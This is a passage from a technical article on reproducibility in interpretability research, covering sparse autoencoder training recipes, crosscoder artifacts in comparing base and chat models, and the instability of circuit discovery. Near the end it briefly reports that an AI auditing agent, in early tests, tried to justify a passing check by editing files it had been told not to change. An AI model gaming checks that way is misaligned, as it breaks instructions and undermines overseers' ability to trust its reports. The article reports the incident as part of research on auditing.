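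The earlier results weren't necessarily wrong, since ghost gradients may have helped the January 2024 recipe. But a reader could not have known that the benefit depended on bugs elsewhere in the code, and the March post doesn't specify which bugs the team fixed.

Anthropic replaced the old recipe in April. The new one combined the length-weighted penalty with transposed starting weights and no longer subtracted the decoder bias. It used neither resampling nor ghost gradients, because fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training and neither method lowered the loss. It also worked with several million features, whereas large SAEs trained with the old recipe often had many dead or nearly identical features. Anthropic did not test every change separately, so we can't tell which of them made ghost gradients unnecessary.

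The definition of "dead" also changed, from inactive for 2 million tokens in January to inactive for 10 million samples in April. Fewer features count as dead under a longer window, but that alone is unlikely to explain the drop from more than 50% dead features to less than 1%.

Two laboratories can reach different verdicts on a setting without either making a mistake, as happened with Adam's $\beta_1$. This setting controls how much of the past gradients Adam averages into each step, and 0 means none. Google DeepMind tried 0 instead of 0.99 and adopted it because results improved in some experiments and stayed the same in others. By then, Anthropic had found that the choice no longer mattered in its own setup.

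DeepMind also found that the effect of one setting can depend on another. Removing the subtraction of the decoder bias made results slightly worse at $\beta_1 = 0.99$ and made roughly no difference at $\beta_1 = 0$. Testing a single change in one library therefore shows only whether it helps with that library's other defaults.

The March reassessment removed only one version of the extra loss for dead features, along with any result that depended on it. Researchers continued to use other versions, such as Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss and Anthropic's later pre-act loss.

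### Rare features that share one direction

A feature's density is the share of tokens on which it is active. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, most features of very wide SAEs fell into a cluster with extremely low density and had no obvious meaning.

Neel Nanda replicated the work with his own code and found that the encoder vectors of these features all pointed in nearly the same direction, while their decoder vectors looked random. A run with another seed produced the same encoder direction. A direction that recurs across seeds would normally look like a property of the language model, but Nanda could not find anything in the text that it responded to. Anthropic took up the finding in February 2024.

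Anthropic's explanation starts from the decoder bias, which these SAEs subtracted from the input before encoding. The encoder therefore received $u = x - b_{\text{dec}}$. Some of the transformer's neurons are only weakly active on any text, so for them $u_j$ is nearly the same number, $c_j$, on every token. A feature's value before the activation function splits into

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_{j\,\text{weak}} w_j c_j + b}_{\text{almost constant}} \;+ \sum_{j\,\text{other}} w_j u_j$$

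The first sum works like an additional bias. Suppose a feature has found no useful decoder direction, so that every time it fires the loss pushes $h$ down. Let $\delta > 0$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$. A plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the bias and the weights on the weak neurons by

$$\Delta b = -\eta\,\delta, \qquad \Delta w_j = -\eta\,\delta\,c_j$$

Each step moves the weak neurons' weights along $-c$, which makes the feature harder to activate. According to Anthropic, the same pressure also drives the weights on all the other neurons toward zero. The remaining encoder vector points roughly along $-c$. Every failing feature ends up with this direction because they all receive the same input. Other seeds give a similar direction because $c$ depends mainly on the language model and the data.

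Two observations support this account. Ordinary features put similar weights on the same weak neurons, as expected if the loss sometimes pushes those features down too, but they also have large weights elsewhere. The decoder vectors look random because features that rarely fire get few decoder updates. Nanda had also tried to remove the cluster by keeping the encoder vectors orthogonal to the shared direction, but a new cluster formed around a different direction, which is unsurprising if many combinations of weak neurons can serve as a negative bias.

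Anthropic called this a potential account and reported that some of its implications held on larger models. If the account is right, the shared direction should disappear from code that doesn't subtract the decoder bias, because $u_j$ is then close to zero for a weak neuron and its weight barely changes. The useless features could remain, since Anthropic attributes them to the L1 penalty, which suppresses features before they reach a useful direction.

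Two independent codebases produced the same direction because both had copied the same subtraction, so the direction reflected the training recipe rather than the transformer. The usual comparison of decoder vectors would have given these features a low score. Comparing only encoder vectors would have matched almost all of them, making agreement between seeds look excellent. This is a good reason to require both the encoder and decoder vectors to match, as Paulo and Belrose do.

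### The tanh penalty

An L1 penalty shrinks the activations of useful features. In the same February post, Anthropic described an attempt to avoid this with a penalty that levels off:

$$P(f) = \frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bf)$$

For small $f$, the tanh penalty is close to $Af$, an L1 penalty of strength $A$. For large $f$, it levels off near $A/B$, so it no longer pushes strong activations down. With $A = B = 1$, an activation of 0.1 gets a penalty of about 0.1 under both, but an activation of 10 gets a penalty of 10 under L1 and only about 1 under tanh.

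SAEs with the tanh penalty did better on the usual metrics, with higher loss recovered at a given L0, often by a wide margin. But their features were much harder to interpret, and Anthropic traced this to features that fired too often. The tanh penalty produced many more of these than L1 did, and the most frequent were active on over 10% of tokens. The team varied $A$ and $B$ widely and tried small changes to the architecture, but neither fixed the problem, so they stopped pursuing the penalty.

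Anthropic had no solid explanation for these strong, frequent features. A simple explanation is that tanh penalizes them less than L1 does. A feature that is active on 20% of tokens with a strength of 10 adds an average penalty of 2 per token under L1 and 0.2 under tanh. But Anthropic pointed out that a large enough penalty should then eliminate such features, and it did not.

In January 2025, Anthropic nevertheless published a recipe with a tanh penalty. Its term, $\lambda\tanh(4 f_i\lVert d_i\rVert)$, is the same curve with $B = 4$ and $A = 4\lambda$, applied to the activation times the length of the decoder vector. Much of the code around it was new:

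- JumpReLU had replaced ReLU, and Anthropic used the approximate gradient at the threshold to train every parameter, whereas DeepMind's original used it only for the thresholds.
- The penalty strength rose over the whole of training. In the April 2024 recipe it had reached full strength after 5% of the steps.
- The pre-act loss and a new way of setting the encoder biases kept features from dying.

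JumpReLU may matter most. A ReLU feature can only become sparser by lowering its activations, and the tanh penalty has little effect on strong ones. With JumpReLU, the threshold can also rise, which removes weak activations without shrinking strong ones. The recipe's wide bandwidth helps because it lets many tokens contribute to the threshold's gradient. This mechanism is plausible, but the recipe's description does not mention high-frequency features.

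The unclear starting threshold also changes how this penalty acts early in training, even though the formula is the same. At the starting decoder length of about 0.58, a feature just above the threshold incurs about 23% of the maximum penalty if the threshold is 0.1 and about 99% if it is 1.11. With the higher threshold, the penalty would begin as little more than a count of active features.

Users of SAELens' version have had good results with the recipe on Gemma 2 2B, so the February 2024 verdict evidently applied only to tanh in one setup. Someone could easily check whether the high-frequency features are gone by training an SAE with the recipe and counting the features that are active on more than 10% of tokens.

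### Crosscoders and concepts found only in the chat model

The next case concerns a claim about language models. Companies turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by fine-tuning it on conversations. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a tool that can compare the two. A crosscoder is an SAE that reads the activations of both models on the same text. It computes a single activation $f_j$ for each feature but has a separate decoder vector for each model:

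$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If a feature's base decoder vector has a length near zero, the feature seems to play no part in the base model. Researchers measure this with

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

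which is 1 for a feature with no base decoder vector, 0.5 for one with equal lengths and 0 for one with no chat decoder vector. In early crosscoders the features fell into three clear groups around these values. The natural conclusion was that the group near 1, the "chat-only" features, held concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, had reason to doubt this because relatively few of the chat-only features were interpretable. They found two ways the L1 loss can make a feature look exclusive to the chat model when its concept is also present in the base model.

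The first, which they call complete shrinkage, comes from how the penalty combines the two decoder lengths. The original crosscoder penalizes $f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, the penalty coefficient is 0.8, and the reconstruction error is squared. As in an ordinary L1 SAE, the best contribution to each model is its true strength minus half the coefficient, or zero if that is negative. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activation vectors joined end to end would instead penalize the length of the joined decoder vector, $\sqrt{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert^2 + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}$, which shrinks both contributions by the same percentage:

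| | Chat | Base | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Sum of the two lengths | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Length of the joined vector | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

With the crosscoder's penalty, the concept appears to be absent from the base model. Anthropic chose this penalty deliberately. According to a 2025 note in its Transformer Circuits Thread, summing the lengths encourages exclusive features, and the joined version does not produce them. So anyone who builds a crosscoder by joining the activations and passing them to a standard SAE library gets a different answer about what fine-tuning added, even though both penalties are called L1.

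The second problem, latent decoupling, arises because the L1 loss is the same whether one feature or two represent a concept. A shared feature with activation 3 and two decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty of $3 \times (1 + 1) = 6$. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that fire on the same tokens reconstruct both models equally well, and their combined penalty is also $3 \times 1 + 3 \times 1 = 6$. If only one model represents the concept in some texts, an accurate dictionary needs three features, one shared and two exclusive, whereas the misleading dictionary needs only two. Minder and colleagues show that the L1 loss is the same for both dictionaries, so training a crosscoder with limited space can favor the misleading one.

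BatchTopK favors a shared feature over a pair of exclusive features because it limits the number of active features, and the shared feature counts as one while the pair counts as two. It also doesn't penalize decoder lengths, so it doesn't push a small base decoder vector to zero.

### Measuring whether a feature is exclusive

To find out how often this happens, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It takes the direction that a chat-only feature writes in the chat model and asks how much of it is present in the base model whenever the feature fires. For a set of target vectors $y(x)$, they find the number $\beta_j$ that makes $\beta_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$ fit the targets best:

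$$\beta_j = \frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot y(x)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2 \sum_x f_j(x)^2}$$

They then divide the base model's value by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the direction is missing from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

Minder and colleagues test for each problem with a different target. If shrinkage removed the base decoder vector, the concept should appear in the crosscoder's reconstruction error, so the first target is that error, calculated without feature $j$'s own contribution. If other base features represent the concept, it should appear in the reconstruction, which is the second target. They call a feature genuinely chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

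They trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, both with an L0 of about 100. They later repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. The percentages are the exclusive-looking features that the test identified as false, using a ratio above 0.6 as the criterion:

| Models compared | L1: exclusive features | False | BatchTopK: exclusive features | False |
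|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |

On Gemma, changing the loss cut the apparent number of new concepts by a factor of 24. A ratio of 0.6 is a lenient threshold, so not all of the remaining third of the L1 features are genuine. Only 13 features of the L1 crosscoder had ratios below 0.2, compared with 301 of the BatchTopK crosscoder. BatchTopK thus found more concepts nearly absent from the base model, although it labeled far fewer features as exclusive.

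There is also direct evidence of decoupling. In 109 pairs of features in the L1 crosscoder, the chat direction of a chat-only feature and the base direction of a base-only feature had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features fired mainly on different texts. Some of those pairs may reflect a real change, in which both models represent a concept the same way but use it in different contexts.

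The crosscoders differed in more than their sparsity loss. The BatchTopK version had an auxiliary loss for dead features. On Llama 3.1 8B, it also needed starting weights with a smaller norm to converge, and $k$ fell from 1,000 to 200 over the first 5,000 steps to prevent dead features. These choices could affect the exact counts, but the sparsity loss is almost certainly the main cause, because the L1 problems follow from the L1 loss and recur in all five pairs.

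Minder and colleagues also examined an L1 crosscoder that Connor Kissane and colleagues had trained independently on the same layer of the same Gemma models. It had 16,384 features instead of 73,728, and just 265 were chat-only. Many of these showed signs of complete shrinkage, even more strongly than in the first crosscoder. On the measure of decoupling, 17.7% of the chat-only features had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of the range for shared features. This independent replication had confirmed the three groups of features, but it had the same flaw because it used the same loss.

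Kissane's training data lacked the chat template, the special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. That may partly explain the small number of chat-only features, since 40% of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder fired mainly on template tokens. Someone who compared only the feature counts of the two L1 crosscoders could have attributed the difference to the code, when the data and dictionary size also differed.

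### What the change of loss did not affect

The two Gemma crosscoders captured about the same amount of the chat model's behavior. Minder and colleagues ran text through the base model, added the chat model's share of selected features to the base model's activations at layer 13, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the predictions differed from the real chat model's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. Using all the features reduced the KL divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens measured, with almost identical results for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders.

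$\Delta$ identified the features responsible better in the BatchTopK crosscoder than in the L1 crosscoder. The researchers took the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta$ from each crosscoder and compared the upper half with the lower half. With BatchTopK, the upper half reduced the distance on the first nine tokens by 50% and the lower half by 6%. With L1, the upper half did no better than the lower half, and sometimes did worse. When the researchers ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the upper half nearly matched BatchTopK's upper half.

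The L1 dictionary was therefore usable, and the error was reading a decoder length of zero as the absence of a concept. Researchers with an L1 crosscoder can apply latent scaling to it without retraining. Comparing the two crosscoders on reconstruction alone, or on how much behavior they capture, would not have shown any problem with the L1 version.

Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder can't tell whether a genuine chat-specific feature is a concept learned during fine-tuning or an old one that the chat model uses in new situations. Their experiments covered only small models and middle layers. Over full responses, the reconstruction error contained at least as much information about the chat model's behavior as the dictionary did.

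BatchTopK may also miss features that are exclusive to one model. It ranks features by their combined effect on both models, so a shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each ranks above an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in one. When Minder and colleagues selected features separately for each model, they found more chat-only features, but the number of genuine ones did not increase.

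Later work suggests that the bias does hide real differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model's exclusive features, because standard crosscoders tend to learn shared ones. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tests several methods on ten models, each fine-tuned to have one narrow, known behavior. A BatchTopK crosscoder with a sparsity budget of 200 found a feature that could steer the behavior in five of the models, and one with a budget of 400 did so in four. The paper's own method, which also reserves space for features the models don't share, succeeded in all ten. The zeros for the reasoning and medical models in the table are therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning added nothing new to those models.

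## Evidence from circuit analysis: many settings varied at once, and research code run again

No study seems to have measured how often a claim about SAE features changes when many defensible settings vary at once. Researchers have done this for circuits, the subsets of a model's components and connections that supposedly produce one behavior. Their experiments mostly use one library, so they measure the effect of settings rather than of independently written code. But settings account for much of the difference between libraries.

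### How circuit discovery works

A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should predict "Mary". Circuit-discovery code treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge connects each component to every later one that reads its output. The code works in three steps:

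1. It scores each edge by how much the answer changes when that edge carries its value from a corrupted prompt, such as one with three different names. Faster methods estimate the scores from gradients.
2. It keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit.
3. It ablates all the other edges and measures how much of the behavior remains.

The last step gives a faithfulness score. For IOI, let $\Delta$ be the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one:

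$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{circuit}}}{\Delta_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

At 100%, the circuit alone prefers the right name as strongly as the full model does.

### The score depends on the ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. It then retested the published IOI circuit, which originally had a reported faithfulness of 87%. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially. The score fell when the replacement values came from one corrupted prompt instead of an average over many, and when the test ignored the token positions that the circuit specifies. When the test followed the original hypothesis most closely, with specific edges and positions, the median score was well over 100%.

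The order of averaging also matters. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit prefers it by 3 and 1.5. Averaging the differences first gives 2.25/2.25, or 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average 188%. Per-token explained variance has the same weakness, because its denominator can also be close to zero. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that extremely poor scores on single prompts usually come from a near-zero denominator rather than a bad circuit.

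Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit should be beyond dispute. One program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same in every prompt. The edge belongs in the circuit if its value is replaced with zeros, which destroys the position information, but not if it is replaced with the value from another prompt, which changes nothing. An earlier benchmark tested three algorithms that used values from other prompts, but graded them against the correct circuit for zeros, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges instead of whole components, then graded all three against the correct circuit for values from other prompts. All three recovered it perfectly.

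### Settings that change which edges the code finds

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied the scoring formula, the averaging and the replacement values. They measured overlap as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. For Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, on a task that requires naming a later year, six of seven configurations gave circuits that disagreed with the model on 19–20% of prompts, yet these six circuits' overlap with the most typical circuit ranged from 9% to 100%. On IOI, the circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence about circuits that match the model's behavior.

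Resampling only the prompts produced circuits with an average overlap of 56% across three models and three tasks. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

A better formula can remove some of this variation. The usual one, EAP-IG, moves the input from corrupted to clean in small steps and multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each step's gradient by the change during that step. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and stays at 1 in the second, where the gradient is 10. EAP-IG gives a score of 6, while the new formula gives 2 because it multiplies the second gradient by a change of zero. Under resampling, circuits found with the new formula overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

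Circuits still depended on prompt wording under the new formula. In GPT-2 small, two groups of sentence templates for subject-verb agreement produced circuits that shared almost no edges.

### A grid of 18,480 analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, carried out the largest test of how such choices affect a final claim. The design is a multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in psychology in 2016. Instead of choosing one defensible analysis, the researcher runs every combination of defensible choices and reports all the results. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and registered the plan before the main run:

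| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective used to score edges | 7 |
| Ablation method | 7 |
| Corrupted text, for the five ablation methods that use it | 4 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |
| Evaluation metric | 4 |
| Size threshold | 3 |

The ablation methods and corrupted texts combine in $5 \times 4 + 2 = 22$ ways. That makes $7 \times 22 \times 2 \times 5 = 1{,}540$ discovery runs, or 18,480 analyses across the four metrics and three thresholds. All of them study IOI in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges in this version of the graph, and use AutoCircuit, the library that Miller and colleagues released.

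One of the seven objectives failed in all 220 of its runs, on the library's own standard task, because the library's code raised an error when it computed a mean squared error against an integer target. Mahale did not fix the code because the library was itself under test, which left 15,840 analyses. No circuit passed the threshold in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 produced a claim.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement gave the dominant layers (early, middle or late) and how widely the circuit spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of analyses (95% interval 72.5–73.8%, computed by resampling individual analyses rather than pairs). The pre-registered threshold for calling the evidence unstable was 20%. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behavior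 to a distributed circuit mainly in early layers, and the next most common (28%) to a sparse circuit mainly in late layers.

Standardizing any one choice helps only a little:

| Held fixed | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Scoring objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted text | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
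| Seed | 73.1% |

The last row doesn't prove that seeds are harmless, because most pairs would disagree anyway with everything else still varying. A better baseline would be the disagreement between analyses that differ only in seed.

The combination of ablation method and corrupted text accounted for 79% of the variance in circuit size (on a log scale), while the metric accounted for less than 1%. Yet fixing the metric stabilized the claims more than fixing any other choice.

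### How much of this is circuit size

The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its edges, partly because the circuits vary so much in size, from 10 to 10,000 edges. Even if a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, their overlap is only 0.1%. The sizes that Mahale reports imply that one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs, so the overlap in those pairs could not exceed 4% whichever edges the code chose.

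Circuit size also affects the claims. Among circuits of equal size, 27.5% of pairs led to different statements, down from 73.2%. When size is also removed from the statement, leaving only the dominant layers, the figure is 27.1%.

Mahale compared these circuits with random sets of edges of the same sizes. With all sizes pooled, the random circuits seemed more stable, with 67.7% of pairs differing. Among circuits of equal size the order reversed, with 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. Some of the sizes show why:

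| Edges | Analyses | Discovered circuits: pairs that differ | Random circuits: pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A random set of 1,000 edges touches every component in the model, so it always leads to the same statement. Agreement among the largest discovered circuits is uninformative for the same reason. Without the circuits of 5,000 and 10,000 edges, about 45% of equal-sized pairs differ, which is probably a fairer figure than 27.5%. Small discovered circuits agree much more often than random ones, so discovered circuits contain information, but not enough to settle which layers matter.

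The study covers one model, one task and one library. Mahale has registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160M but has not yet run it. The threshold discarded 78% of the analyses that used sufficiency (how well the circuit works alone) but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness (the effect of removing the circuit). As a result, 52% of the claims came from analyses that used comprehensiveness, instead of the planned 25%, and a more even mix could have given a higher or lower rate.

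The author also chose the program that writes the statements. Other size categories gave rates of 70–77%, and dropping size from the statement gave 57%. Another kind of claim might be much more stable. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention heads that attend to the previous token in four Pythia models, each trained with nine seeds. The heads emerged at about the same point in training in every seed, but their positions varied considerably more. Claims about which layers matter may therefore be among the less stable claims about a circuit.

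### Can different circuits do the same computation?

Low overlap would matter less if the circuits did the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in a text, using five Pythia models and words of different frequencies. In the largest model, two circuits found with words of similar frequency overlapped by only 38%. But edges that appeared for just one frequency range helped almost as much with other words as with words in that range. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

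Mahale tested this objection by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. The paired circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.015. He concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

The two results may be about different kinds of circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit that Bayat Makou and colleagues compared recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits were about 51% accurate, probably no better than guessing between two names. Two circuits that guess will naturally disagree. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for large circuits with 95% accuracy, but at that accuracy kappa depends on whether the circuits' few mistakes coincide, and circuits could share a mechanism and still fail on different prompts.

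Bayat Makou and colleagues also report a rare difference between two codebases for one method. In early tests on Pythia, the metrics collapsed when they used the original code for ACDC, an algorithm that removes edges one at a time. They switched to AutoCircuit's version, which worked. Miller and colleagues had compared the speed of the two programs but not the circuits they find.

### An AI agent that reruns research code

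In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but not comparable, because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues call for a shared system for auditing experiments.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) automated part of such an audit. Their agent, MechEvalAgent, runs a project's code, tries to replicate the results without seeing the report, and tests the findings on a new model or new data. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects, only ten of which were written by people. An AI research agent produced the other 20, half of which were replications of known results and half answers to open questions.

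More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the plan, code and conclusions were consistent. The most common consistency failure was missing error bars or statistical tests, which occurred in all 20 AI-written projects and four of the ten human-written ones.

The 90% figure overstates how many results were wrong. A project could fail because it repeated a block of code or because of an error that a later block fixed. The agent also ran the checklist three times, and one failure in any run counted. With ten checks and a 2% chance of a mistaken failure on each check in each run, a flawless project would still fail at least one check about 45% of the time.

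Some failures were serious. One AI-written report gave a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, and the replication gave 0.72. The original code used only the first 20 examples, an undocumented choice, whereas MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and used them all. The agent had in effect written a second implementation, and comparing the two results revealed the difference. Among the human-written projects, one lacked the code for two reported analyses and another had a notebook file that would not open.

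Human experts using the same checklist agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80% of checks. The agent flagged 67 of the 87 problems the experts found and 51 others, some of which reflect different readings of the checklist. Agreement was only 30–40% on whether code was redundant. Overall agreement rose to 89% when a check counted as failed only if at least two of the three runs failed it. Versions of the agent that could not run code agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time.

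Only one expert judged each project, and all three experts were co-authors of the study. In early tests, the agent sometimes tried to justify a pass by editing files it had been told not to change.

### What carries over to sparse autoencoders

Ablation choices directly affect SAE research through both loss recovered and the circuits that researchers build from SAE features. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports faithfulness scores from 0.07 to 3.48 for such circuits, where 1 is ideal. For Pythia, the study automatically included the embedding and layer-0 features, and a different rule for including features could change the score.

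Effects on behavior can also be more stable than the list of parts in a circuit. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used two samples of prompts to build circuits from SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. The circuits' edges overlapped by 58–77%, but the steering vectors made from them had cosine similarities of 0.90–0.97. Both samples used the same SAEs, so the result doesn't show what would happen with SAEs from another library.

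Combining many runs also helps. *Certified Circuits* (2026) built each circuit in an image classifier by combining 1,000 randomly reduced versions of the data, and circuits from different seeds overlapped by 97% on average. Bayat Makou and colleagues gained about 5 percentage points of accuracy by keeping only edges found in most runs. An SAE study could base its claims on features that recur across most seeds and libraries.

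Circuit size distorts these comparisons much as a mismatch in L0 distorts comparisons of SAEs.

The percentages don't carry over directly to repeating an SAE study in another library. Mahale's 73.2% comes from combining every option, while someone repeating a study would normally copy the published settings. Relying on each library's defaults is closer to what he tested, because several settings then change together. Like a shared benchmark, his grid also can't detect a bug in the code that every analysis runs.

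A similar grid for SAEs could also vary the library. Testing every combination of two libraries, three ways of normalizing the data, two starting thresholds, two treatments of the decoder bias and five seeds would require 120 SAEs. At Karvonen's price for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, training them would cost about $24.
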